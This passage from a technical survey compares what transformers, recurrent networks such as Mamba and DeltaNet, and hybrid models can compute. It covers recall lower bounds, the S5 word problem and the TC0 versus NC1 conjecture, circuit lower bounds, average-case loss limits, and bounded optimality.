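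*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of reading a list and then answering "what was symbol i?" If Alice has the list and Bob has the question, Alice can run the recurrent network on the list and send Bob its state, and Bob can feed in the question and read off the answer. Bob can recover any symbol from the state, so the state needs about as many bits as the list. If each entry of the state is a p-bit number, a list of N symbols requires at least N/p entries. The proof allows any update function, even a different one at each position, so it covers Mamba, DeltaNet and older nonlinear recurrent networks.

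Allowing some errors raises the recall limit only slightly. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a state of b bits can recall at most b / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1) tokens from a vocabulary of V at error rate ε. For a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 2,450 tokens. Without errors, the same state can recall at most about 2,050.

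All these bounds depend on the question coming after the list. If the question comes first, the network only has to store the index and wait for the right bit.

### Memory and depth

Unlike the bound on transformers for S5, the bound on recall does not depend on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, because it follows just from comparing the number of states with the number of lists.

Recall is easy to compute. A circuit can compare i with every position in parallel, combine each result with the bit at that position through an AND gate, and feed all the outputs into one OR gate. This takes constant depth and no threshold gates, so recall is in AC0, the smallest class in the chain.

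A nonlinear recurrent network with log precision cannot do recall, even though L contains AC0 and the network can, by the earlier result, solve the path problem, which is complete for L. The two results are consistent because a recurrent network reads its input only once, while a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can reread it. Completeness means that a simple procedure can translate every problem in L into the path problem, but that procedure may itself have to reread the input.

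Under log precision, a state with 1,000 entries holds about 20,000 bits at a length of 2^20 (roughly a million) tokens, far too few to store a million bits. At polynomial precision the bound no longer applies, because a single number can hold the whole text.

A transformer can do the lookup with one layer. In the construction of Bhattamishra and colleagues, every position j has a vector T(j) with a number of entries proportional to log N. The dot product of two different vectors is at most 1/4, and that of a vector with itself is at least 3/4. The question about position i produces the query η · T(i), where η is a scaling factor. After softmax, the weight on position i is at least

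1 / (1 + N e^(−η/2))

For N = 2,000, a factor of η = 17.4 puts at least three quarters of the attention on the correct bit, and the feedforward network can recover that bit with a threshold.

Transformers need memory that grows with the length of the text, because they keep a key and a value for every earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory that single layers of a language model need. At 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer takes 512 MiB, while a recurrent layer of their design takes 1.05 MiB at any length. The recurrent layer's memory is about 8.8 million bits, enough to store some 567,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Counting bits therefore does not rule out recall at the usual lengths of text, and recurrent networks that fail at shorter lengths fail for other reasons.

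In practice, recurrent models fail even on inputs short enough to fit in their memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers, although 300 random letters contain only about 1,400 bits. In tests by Merrill, Li and colleagues, a small four-layer recurrent network recalled one bit from a list of 64 with 83% accuracy and from a list of 128 with 68%, although 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers. These networks apparently did not learn to use their memory efficiently. Still, Arora and colleagues found that a larger state almost always improved recall within a given design. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) reports differences between recurrent designs only when the state was small. With four times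 the width, every design solved every version of the task.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, neither fixed-depth transformers nor recurrent networks can do everything the other can. A one-layer transformer can do recall, which no recurrent network with log precision can do. One DeltaNet layer with negative eigenvalues can track five cups as they are shuffled, which no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can do unless TC0 = NC1. If the two classes are equal, recurrent networks with log precision still can't do recall, but the argument that transformers can't track the cups fails.

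Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a separation in favor of recurrent networks without relying on a conjecture, but only against one-layer transformers. A recurrent network of constant size can check whether brackets match when their nesting depth is limited, while a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the input length. Transformers with more layers do not have this problem.

### State-based recall

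A hybrid model uses both attention layers and recurrent layers. It can obviously do recall with the former and track shuffles with the latter. Merrill, Li and colleagues show that it can also solve problems that require both at once. Their example, state-based recall, has an input in three parts:

- a list of n bits
- five pointers, each of which is a position in the list
- a sequence of n swaps, each of which exchanges two of the pointers

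The answer is the bit that the first pointer points to after all the swaps. A Python program could store the pointers in variables a to e, swap two of them on each of the following lines, and end with a request for bits[a].

Take the list 10110110 and the pointers 3, 6, 2, 8 and 5. Three swaps change them as follows.

| Step | Pointers | Bits at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 6, 2, 8, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
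| Swap places 1 and 3 | 2, 6, 3, 8, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | 2, 6, 5, 8, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | 5, 6, 2, 8, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The first pointer ends at position 5, so the answer is 0. Without the swaps it would have been 1.

A hybrid can solve this task with one alternation between recurrent and attention layers, in either order. If the recurrent layers come first, they keep the five pointers in their state and apply the swaps, and an attention layer then looks up the bit at the first pointer. If attention comes first, five heads fetch the bits at the original pointers, and the recurrent layers apply the swaps to these bits. The attention-first construction assumes that the input gives each pointer in unary, with the number p as a run of p marks, while the recurrent-first one also works with binary numbers.

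The recurrent layers here use Gated DeltaNet, which adds to DeltaNet a factor that shrinks the whole state at each token. They need negative eigenvalues to perform the swaps.

Neither kind of layer is believed to solve state-based recall alone. For transformers, suppose the list is 10000 and the pointers are 1 to 5. The answer is then 1 exactly when the swaps return the first object to its place, and deciding this is NC1-complete. A fixed-depth transformer that solved the task would therefore imply that TC0 = NC1. For recurrent networks, suppose the swaps cancel out. The task is then ordinary recall, which requires a state of about n bits. Hybrids therefore have a proven advantage over recurrent networks with log precision, but their advantage over transformers assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1.

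Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on the task, with up to 128 bits and 128 swaps. The hybrid, with three recurrent layers and one attention layer, kept almost perfect accuracy, while the transformer and the recurrent network got worse as the problem grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at the largest size, where guessing gives 50%. Training was sensitive to the learning rate and the random starting weights, and the training texts revealed some intermediate values of the variables. The experiment shows that a hybrid can learn the solution with this help, but the theorems do not imply that the other two must fail at 128 swaps.

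### Blank tokens and Boolean formulas

Fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens compute exactly FO-uniform TC0. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that hybrid models, also with polynomially many blanks, can recognise every language in FO-uniform NC1.

The proof uses Barrington's theorem to turn any problem in NC1 into a polynomially long sequence of swaps, and a first-order formula can describe the swap at each position. The model gets one blank for each swap. Attention layers first compute the swap at every blank, which transformers can do because the translation requires only constant depth. The recurrent layers then compose the swaps from left to right, and the final arrangement determines the answer.

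Evaluating Boolean formulas is one such problem, and Buss proved in 1987 that it is complete for NC1. The input contains the formula in Polish notation, where each operator comes before its two arguments, so (0 OR 1) AND 1 becomes AND OR 0 1 1. By the theorem, a hybrid with enough blanks can evaluate every such formula, but a transformer cannot, however many blanks it has, unless TC0 = NC1.

Recurrent networks cannot evaluate these formulas at log precision either, because they would have to store too many operators. After reading AND OR, a network must be in a different state than after AND AND, because the continuation 0 1 1 makes the first formula true and the second false. For any two different sequences of n operators, some continuation gives them different values, so the state must distinguish 2^n sequences. Blanks do not help, because even in a text of n^c tokens, each number has only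 c log n bits, which is still far too few.

The construction needs about four million blanks for a balanced formula with 1,024 inputs. Merrill, Li and colleagues leave open whether a hybrid without blanks can evaluate Boolean formulas, and whether more than one alternation between layer types adds power. Hybrids without blanks can solve one NC1-complete problem, state-based recall, but translating other problems into it may need more room than the input provides.

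They also note that their result extends from NC1 to the larger class PNC1, which is also an upper bound for hybrids, apart from details of uniformity. The extension relies on the theorem that DeltaNet can solve PNC1-complete problems, which requires polynomial precision. At that precision, the memory bound no longer separates hybrids from recurrent networks.

### Lookups that depend on earlier lookups

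Adding recurrent layers to a transformer never reduces what it can compute, but replacing attention layers with recurrent ones can. Finding the birthplace of someone's father, for example, takes two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first. In the formal version of this task, the text contains tables of two functions f₁ and f₂ on the numbers 1 to n, followed by a number x, and the answer is f₁(f₂(x)). A transformer can do this with two attention layers, one for each lookup.

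In *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026) prove, without relying on any conjecture, that if a hybrid has only one attention layer, the product of its precision, its width and the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer must be at least about √n. At log precision, such a hybrid with fixed width and depth therefore fails once n is large enough.

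The proof treats the network's computation as a conversation among three people who each speak once. The first knows the tables f₁ and f₂ but not x, the second knows x and f₁, and the third knows x and f₂.

1. The person with both tables runs the recurrent layers over them and passes on their states at the end of each table.
2. The person who knows x and f₁ uses these states to work out the query for the final token, adds up the attention contributions from the table of f₁, and passes on the total.
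3. The person who knows x and f₂ adds the contributions from the other table, finishes the computation and gives the answer.

The messages contain only a few vectors, so a small network would let the parties communicate using few bits. But a known theorem shows that they must exchange at least about √n bits.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, study longer chains of lookups. A transformer with L + 1 attention layers can solve their task with L lookup steps at a size that grows only as a power of log n. A hybrid with L − 1 attention layers needs a size of at least a small power of n, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each attention layer. For L = 2, the hybrid has one attention layer and 4,096 recurrent layers, and the bound is n^(1/1024). This is smaller than log n, the number of bits needed to write down a position,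 until the text has roughly 2^14,000 tokens, so the theorem gives no useful limit for texts of realistic length. For a single attention layer, Eitan and colleagues prove a much stronger bound.

They also trained small hybrids on function tables with 25 to 30 entries. A model with one attention layer followed by four Gated DeltaNet layers reached 26% accuracy on two composed functions, compared with about 4% for guessing. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with linear attention raised accuracy to 58%. In their own design, the later layers can follow attention links from one stored token to another, and a version that follows two links reached 99%. These models were only 16 numbers wide, so the experiment shows how networks behave when memory is tight.

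The table below assumes a fixed number of layers, log precision, one pass through the network and no blanks. The hybrid may have any fixed number of attention layers, and the input to the S5 problem is a sequence of swaps. "Conditional" means the entry holds if TC0 ≠ NC1. Mamba's failure on S5 is proved without this assumption if its numbers keep only a fixed number of digits after the point, because S5 contains parity.

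| Architecture | Recall | S5 word problem | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Can (proved) | Cannot (conditional) | Cannot (conditional) |
| Mamba | Cannot (proved) | Cannot (conditional) | Cannot (proved) |
| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Cannot (proved) | Can (proved) | Cannot (proved) |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Cannot (proved) | Can (proved) | Cannot (proved) |
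| Hybrid of attention and DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Can (proved) | Can (proved) | Can (proved) |

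## How firm the limit is, and whether it holds on typical inputs

Most limits on transformers, S4 and Mamba in the sections above assume the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. They are also worst-case limits, so a network that gets one long shuffle in a billion wrong counts as failing. Log loss is an average over typical texts, so the limits matter to prediction only if the conjecture is true and the failures are common.

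### Known bounds on threshold circuits

Nobody has ruled out that TC0 equals P. Chen and Tell (2018), in *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds*, point out that TC0 circuits might even solve every problem in EXP^NP, the class of problems a machine can solve in exponential time if it gets instant answers to questions in NP. Chen, Tal and Wang (April 2026) still listed a closely related separation as a big open problem.

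In these open problems, the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. More is known when one algorithm has to generate all the circuits. *Lower bounds against weakly-uniform threshold circuits* (Chen, Kabanets and Kinne) proves that TC0 circuits generated this way cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. A log-precision transformer with the same weights at every length therefore cannot compute the permanent, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. But the permanent is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so this result does not show that such a transformer cannot track cups.

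For unrestricted threshold circuits, the best general lower bounds are on the number of wires. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in the 1990s that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1+c^−d) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. For a million bits, ignoring constant factors, this is 10.7 million wires at depth 2, 2.7 million at depth 3 and 1.18 million at depth 5. A circuit needs a million wires to read the input, so the bound at depth 5 is only 18% higher than that.

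The bound for parity cannot get much better, because Paturi and Saks found circuits that compute parity with only n^(1+O(1.62^−d)) wires. *Depth-d Threshold Circuits vs. Depth-(d+1) AND-OR Trees* (Hatami, Hoza and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of similar strength for a function that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with about n wires and one more level. Current methods can therefore show that a circuit is one level too shallow, but they are far from showing that a problem needs a number of levels that grows with n.

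### Why a small improvement would be enough for shuffles

The parity bound also applies to the S5 word problem. If each 0 becomes the identity and each 1 a swap of the first two elements, the product is that swap exactly when the number of ones is odd. For this problem, however, a slightly better bound would prove the whole conjecture.

Allender and Koucký (2009) discovered this in *Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* by cutting a word into blocks. Suppose a constant-depth circuit could multiply n permutations with n³ wires. For a million permutations, it would need 10^18 wires. Instead, one can divide the million permutations into 100,000 blocks of ten, multiply each block with a ten-input version of the circuit, which has 1,000 wires, and repeat this with the 100,000 products. After six rounds, a single permutation remains. The whole circuit uses 111,111 of these small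 circuits, so it has about 1.1 × 10^8 wires and six times the depth.

If a circuit of depth d₀ with n^k wires solves the S5 word problem, applying it repeatedly to blocks of n^ε permutations gives a circuit of depth about d₀/ε with about n^(1+ε(k−1)) wires. Choosing a small ε brings the exponent as close to 1 as desired while the depth stays constant. So if the S5 word problem is in TC0, it has constant-depth circuits with fewer than n^1.0001 wires. A proof that it needs n^1.0001 wires at every constant depth would therefore show that TC0 ≠ NC1. The known bound does not prove this because its exponent gets closer to 1 as the depth increases.

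Chen and Tell show that the exponent may even fall exponentially with depth, as it does in the known bound, provided that it falls slowly enough. One can see why by letting the blocks grow. Once the first round has reduced a million permutations to 100,000, larger blocks cost no more in total:

| Round | Permutations | Block size | Wires with n³ circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^8 |
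| 2 | 100,000 | 32 | 1.0 × 10^8 |
| 3 | 3,125 | 175 | 1.0 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 5,832 |

Four rounds now replace six, with about three times as many wires. As the number of rounds increases, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 shrinks exponentially rather than in proportion to 1/d.

Chen and Tell therefore need a bound of the form n^(1+c^−d), like the existing one, but with c arbitrarily close to 1. At depth 10, the exponent exceeds 1 by 0.00015 for c = 2.41 and by 0.19 for c = 1.18. Proving the bound with c ≈ 1.18 would show that depth-2 threshold circuits need about n³ wires for the S5 word problem, which would itself be a new result.

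A known barrier may rule out many proofs of stronger circuit bounds. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that many proofs of circuit bounds contain an efficient test that distinguishes hard functions from easy ones. Such proofs cannot work against a circuit class that can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell from random ones. Allender and Koucký argued that this barrier does not rule out proving a bound of n^(1+ε) that holds at every depth. But Chen and Tell point to a candidate pseudorandom function, due to Miles and Viola, that threshold circuits of depth d can compute with n^(1+O(1/d)) wires. If the candidate is secure, bounds of that strength require a proof that contains no such test.

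Chen and Tell also prove that some problem in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) would lie outside TC0 if an algorithm could efficiently distinguish threshold circuits that accept almost every input from those that reject almost every input, for circuits with n^(1+1.61^−d) wires. The existing algorithm covers only n^(1+c^−d) wires, with c above 30. Such an algorithm would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, even if it reached the required size.

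The support for TC0 ≠ NC1 is therefore indirect. If the classes were equal, constant-depth circuits could multiply n permutations of five elements with only slightly more wires than are needed to read them, and nobody has found such circuits in the four decades since Barrington's theorem. Nobody has proved even modest lower bounds either, so the conjecture has no substantial partial result behind it.

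### Limits that do not need the conjecture

Researchers had already proved some limits on one-layer transformers without relying on unproven conjectures. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first such proof for several layers. Its task is a chain of L lookups, in which each result, together with part of a query, determines where to look in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in the reverse of the order in which they are used, followed by the query.

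A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. One layer can fetch the starting value, and each later layer can do one lookup. With L layers, the network fails whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d the number of entries per head and p the number of bits per entry. This holds for L up to roughly log log n.

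The proof treats the parts of the prompt as players, ordered as they appear in the text. Each round corresponds to a layer, and in each round a player can question those earlier in the text. The earlier players then forget the questions, because earlier tokens in a language model cannot depend on later ones. Chen and colleagues show that after every round, a large set of possible early tables still produces the same messages to the later players. After L rounds, the last player has received identical messages for two tables that require different answers.

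The theorem has little bearing on networks of realistic size. For two layers the bound is n^(1/256), which is 1.06 for a million tokens. Each number needs at least about log n bits, so the bound excludes nothing until n^(1/256) exceeds log₂ n, at roughly 2^2,950 tokens. The theorem is still useful because it proves that no fixed number of layers is enough as the text grows.

The proof requires information to flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. If tokens can also attend to later ones, a transformer can combine neighbouring tables in a tree and needs only about log L layers. Chen and colleagues explain why nobody has comparable bounds for these two-way transformers. A circuit needs at least about n² wires to simulate one attention layer, and the known bounds on threshold circuits only cover circuits with far fewer wires. A strong limit on two-way transformers would therefore be a breakthrough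 in circuit theory.

Limits are harder to prove for simpler lookup chains, in which the network applies one function after another without extra query parts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reviews the proofs for networks with several layers. Each proof assumes TC0 ≠ NC1, restricts where the network can attend, or uses a more complicated task like that of Chen and colleagues.

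For linear recurrent networks, there is a much stronger bound. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, consider a text that gives a starting number and then tables of functions f₁, f₂ and so on, each on the numbers 1 to N. The answer is the result of applying them all in order. To compose L + 3 functions, a network with L layers, d numbers in each layer's state and p bits per number must satisfy

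d²p ≥ constant · N / L³

With four layers, a million table entries and 20-bit numbers, d must be at least about 28 if the constant is 1. Eight layers are enough to compose the same seven functions with a single number per state.

The proof uses the pair (A, b) that summarises a block of tokens' effect on a linear layer's state. The pair has d² + d entries of p bits each, so each block can communicate its effect in about d²p bits per layer. An L-layer network can therefore be simulated by a communication protocol with L rounds, and a theorem about pointer chasing gives the minimum message length. The bound covers both DeltaNet and Mamba. A nonlinear recurrent network can solve the task in one layer with about log N bits, by the same method it uses to follow a path in a sorted graph. This proves that nonlinear networks have an advantage over linear ones of fixed depth and log precision, which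 the earlier argument by Merrill, Jiang and colleagues could show only by assuming a conjecture.

None of these proofs applies to tracking five shuffled cups, which is the S5 word problem. They work only when the tables contain more information than the messages can carry, but a block of shuffles can be summarized by its product, one of 120 permutations, in seven bits. The hard part is computing the product in few steps, so proving a limit seems to require progress in circuit complexity.

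### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

Even if TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer's errors on some sequences of shuffles need not cause any noticeable loss.

Suppose one instruction in ten, chosen at random, puts all five cups back in their original order. The task is as hard as before in the worst case, because a text may contain no resets. But only the instructions after the last reset matter, so a predictor that reads just the last 100 instructions can be wrong only if none of them is a reset, which happens in about one text in 38,000. Using Liu and colleagues' construction, a transformer needs only seven layers to multiply 100 shuffles, whatever the length of the text.

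He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Ceiling of a Task* by defining a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on random inputs. A problem outside TC0 can have a ceiling close to 1, as the resets show. For uniformly random words over A5, they report a ceiling of 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, up to a term that shrinks faster than any power of n. They credit this to a 2013 result by Miles and Viola.

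### Disguising one word as a random one

Random words over A5 are hard because a circuit can turn any word into a random one and still recover the original product. To disguise the word g₁, g₂, …, g_n, choose n + 1 random group elements r₀, r₁, …, r_n and replace each gᵢ by

hᵢ = rᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ rᵢ

In the product of the new word, every rᵢ in the middle meets its inverse and cancels, so

h₁h₂ ⋯ h_n = r₀⁻¹ (g₁g₂ ⋯ g_n) r_n

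Multiplying by r₀ on the left and r_n⁻¹ on the right gives back the original product.

For example, if the turns on the dial with 60 positions are 10, 20 and 5, and the random elements are 7, 33, 50 and 12, then the new turns are 10 − 7 + 33 = 36, 20 − 33 + 50 = 37 and 5 − 50 + 12, which is 27 modulo 60. They add up to 40 modulo 60, and 40 + 7 − 12 = 35, the sum of the original turns.

Once r₀ is fixed, every word h₁ to h_n of length n comes from exactly one choice of r₁ to r_n. The new word is therefore uniformly random, whatever the original word and r₀ were. A constant-depth circuit can produce it, since each hᵢ is a product of three elements.

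Allender, Santhanam and colleagues (2012), in *Uniform Derandomization from Pathetic Lower Bounds*, use this disguise for S5 and note that Goldwasser and colleagues had observed it earlier. Their circuit decides whether the product of a random word lies in a given set of 60 permutations. Swapping one member of the set at a time and seeing when the answer changes identifies the product in 121 queries. Repeating this with about 10,000n disguises and taking the majority gives the right product for every word.

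The proof by Allender and colleagues applies only to circuits that are wrong on fewer than about one question in 4 × 10^35. To get a problem on which shallow circuits barely beat a coin flip, they then combine n independent questions into one by asking for the parity of the answers. A circuit that names the product of a single random word slightly more often than chance is more relevant to prediction, and with A5 one can treat this case directly.

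### From a slight advantage to every answer

Suppose a predictor names the product of a random word over A5 with probability 1/60 + δ, where δ may be small. Take any word at all, call its product P, and disguise it. Let H be the product of the disguised word and f the predictor's answer, and write f = eH. Here e is the predictor's error, which is the identity when the answer is right. Undoing the disguise gives an estimate of P:

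r₀ f r_n⁻¹ = r₀ e H r_n⁻¹ = (r₀ e r₀⁻¹) P

The estimate is wrong by r₀er₀⁻¹, a conjugate of e, which is the same shuffle as e with the cups renamed. The disguised word carries no information about r₀, so the error e is independent of r₀ and the renaming is completely random. If e is a cyclic shuffle of three cups, r₀er₀⁻¹ is equally likely to be any of the 20 such shuffles. The other types of shuffle in A5 are the identity, the 15 double swaps, and two sets of 12 five-cycles.

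With many disguises of the same word, one can count how often each of the 60 possible estimates appears, but the most frequent one may be wrong. For example, a predictor could be correct 2% of the time and otherwise always be off by a five-cycle from the same set of 12. Each of those 12 wrong answers then appears 8.2% of the time, more often than the right one.

The whole pattern of frequencies identifies the product. Let the error table list the probability of each of the 60 possible values of r₀er₀⁻¹. This table is the same for every word of length n, so one can compute it in advance, for example from disguises of a word of n identities, whose product is known. If a candidate is the true value of P, the estimates will follow the error table shifted by that candidate. The circuit compares the observed frequencies with all 60 shifted tables and chooses the candidate whose table is closest.

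This fails only if two candidates predict the same frequencies, which means that shifting the error table by some shuffle other than the identity leaves it unchanged. The shuffles that leave the table unchanged form a subgroup, and this subgroup is normal because the table gives the same probability to a shuffle and its renamed versions. The only normal subgroups of A5 are the identity alone and the whole group. If the subgroup were the whole group, every entry of the table would be 1/60, but the entry for "no error" is 1/60 + δ. Therefore only the identity leaves the table unchanged, and all 60 candidates predict different frequencies.

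The differences are also large enough to measure. A calculation with the character table of A5, which describes all functions that take the same value on shuffles that differ only by renaming, gives a Euclidean distance of at least 0.95δ between any two shifted tables. With about 30n/δ² disguises, the probability of a wrong choice is below 1 in 60^n for each word. There are only 60^n words of length n, so at least one fixed choice of the random elements works for all of them, and these elements can be built into the circuit.

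The predictor's copies run in parallel and threshold gates do the counting, so the depth stays constant. If δ is at least 1/n^k for some constant k, the size stays polynomial. A TC0 predictor that beat chance by this margin on random words would thus give TC0 circuits that work on every word, and TC0 would equal NC1.

### The loss on the answer token

If a source emits n uniformly random elements of A5 and then their product, the first n elements determine the product, so the Bayes-optimal loss on this last token is 0. A predictor that gives each of the group's 60 elements the same probability has a loss of ln 60 ≈ 4.09 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

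Suppose a model's average loss on the answer is ln 60 − η for some η > 0, and let q be the probability it gives to the correct answer. If one draws an answer at random from the model's own distribution, it is correct with probability E[q], the average of q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

E[q] ≥ e^(E[ln q]) = e^(−ln 60 + η) = e^η / 60 ≥ 1/60 + η/60

The model's success rate therefore exceeds that of guessing by at least η/60. For example, a loss of 4.00 nats gives a success rate of at least 1.83% instead of 1.67%, and the argument above turns such a model into a circuit that is always right. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, then for every constant k, no predictor in TC0 can keep its loss at least 1/n^k below ln 60 for all long words. A linear recurrent layer that applies a full permutation matrix for each token has zero loss on the same source.

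For S5, some of the loss is avoidable. Guessing uniformly among the 120 permutations gives a loss of ln 120 ≈ 4.79 nats. A TC0 circuit can determine whether the product is even or odd by computing the parity of the number of odd permutations in the word. This leaves 60 possibilities and lowers the loss to ln 60 ≈ 4.09 nats.

The loss cannot fall any further for S5, whose only normal subgroups are the identity, A5 and S5 itself. If a predictor knows only whether the product is even or odd, shifting its error table by any even permutation leaves the table unchanged, so the remaining 60 candidates look identical. An accuracy above 1/60 rules out such a table, because each of the 60 even errors would have a probability above 1/60 and the sum would exceed 1. The shifted tables would then all be different again, and the circuit could solve every word.

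The argument is simpler if the source only requires predicting where one ball ends up. After the disguise is undone, a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the four wrong positions, because an even renaming of the cups can send any two positions to any other two. The right position is then the most frequent estimate, so counting the estimates is enough to find it. The loss for five cups therefore stays at about ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

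| Last token after random elements | Loss from guessing | Lowest loss for TC0, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Bayes-optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in Z60 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Product in A4 × Z5 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Product in A5 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
| Product in S5 | 4.79 | 4.09 | 0 |
| One ball's position after shuffles from A5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

All losses are in nats, and the third column gives the limit for long words.

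The limit holds without any conjecture for a weaker kind of transformer. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with constant precision and rounding after every addition computes only functions in AC0. AC0 circuits cannot count exactly, but they can estimate a proportion to within any fixed margin. If such a transformer's loss were below ln 60 by a fixed amount at arbitrarily long lengths, AC0 circuits could compute products in A5 at those lengths by comparing estimated frequencies. They could then also compute parity, by turning each 1 into a double swap, but Håstad's bound shows that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

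### Long texts, and which lengths

The calculation describes what happens as the words get longer while the depth stays fixed, so it sets no minimum loss for a particular network at a particular length. Ten layers can multiply 1,024 shuffles with the tree, so a network of that depth can have zero loss up to this length. Making the network wider does not remove the limit, because the TC0 bound also covers vectors of polynomial length.

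The circuits are non-uniform because the random elements are built into them. The assumption must therefore be that TC0 ≠ NC1 for non-uniform circuits, not just for uniform ones. The non-uniform version is the usual form of the conjecture.

The conjecture also implies only that every family of circuits fails at infinitely many lengths, so a predictor might still do well at some lengths. But padding a word with identities makes it longer without changing the product, so a predictor that does well at a single length between n and n² provides a circuit for all words of length n. Therefore, if TC0 ≠ NC1, there are infinitely many n for which the predictor does no better than the limit at any length from n to n². Any fixed power of n can replace n² here. Extending the limit to every sufficiently large length requires the stronger assumption, used by Allender and colleagues, that each TC0 family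 solves the word problem at no more than finitely many lengths.

The limit also depends on the text omitting the intermediate products. If the text gave the running product after each element, the next one would take a single multiplication. The average gap between predictors is small because only the last token can distinguish them. Every predictor loses at least ln 60 nats on each of the n random elements before it, so for a word of 1,000 elements, the 4.09 nats lost on the answer add only about 0.004 nats per token.

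## The best predictor an architecture can reach

Unless TC0 = NC1, no predictor in TC0, however well trained, can keep its loss on the answer noticeably below ln 60 nats for long random words over A5. Determining whether architectures also have loss floors on ordinary text, and whether each has its own best predictor, requires an exact definition of the lowest loss a family can reach.

### The bounded optimum

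Suppose a source produces a context x and then a next token y, and a network f gives that token the probability f(y|x). The network's expected log loss is L(f) = E[−ln f(y|x)]. For a given architecture, take all networks with width at most s and at most d layers. Their bounded optimum is

B(s, d) = inf L(f)

where inf, the infimum, is the greatest number that none of their losses falls below. The definition uses an infimum because there may be no best network. Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 1, so on a source whose next token is certain, larger and larger weights bring the loss as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it. If every weight has a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many networks and one of them is the best. Every predictor's loss is at least the entropy of the source, so the family's own shortfall is B(s, d) minus that entropy.

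*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity for any set V of allowed predictors and calls it the predictive conditional V-entropy. The definition requires only that if some predictor in V can output a distribution, V also contains a predictor that outputs that distribution whatever it observes. Networks can usually meet this requirement by setting some weights to zero. Adding predictors to V never raises the V-entropy, and when V contains all predictors, the V-entropy equals the ordinary conditional entropy.

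Predictive V-information is the lowest loss that predictors of a given kind can reach without the context, minus the lowest loss they can reach with it. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although no processing can create Shannon information. Similarly, a word over A5 determines its product, but a TC0 predictor can use almost none of that information unless the text also states the product. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also treats usable information as depending on both the predictor's expressiveness and the data.

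*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a bounded-optimal agent for a given machine, set of environments and utility function. The agent runs the program with the highest expected utility among those the machine can run. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, but working out that action may take too long. In chess, a program that searches every line to the end would find the best move but lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best chess results under tournament rules.

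The best program depends on the limits on its computation. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure, and with a deadline of 8 seconds it runs only the 7-second one. Width and depth limit a network in the same way, because one pass through it takes a fixed number of steps.

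For a long random word over A5 followed by its product, the three ideas give different answers, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1:

| Idea | What it specifies | Fixed-depth transformer | Linear recurrent network with full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | The best program | One that gives all 60 elements equal probability | One that multiplies the elements |
| Bounded optimum | The lowest loss | 4.09 nats | 0 |
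| Predictive V-information | How much the context lowers the lowest loss | 0 | 4.09 nats |

### When there is a single limit predictor

Two networks can have the same loss but make different predictions. Whether a family of networks has a single best predictor depends on whether it can also represent an average of its members' predictions.

Suppose two predictors give the token that came next the probabilities a and b. A third predictor that averages them gives it (a + b)/2. Because −ln is a convex function, the average has a lower loss than the two predictors have on average, and the saving is

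ln((a + b)/2) − ½(ln a + ln b) ≥ (a − b)²/8

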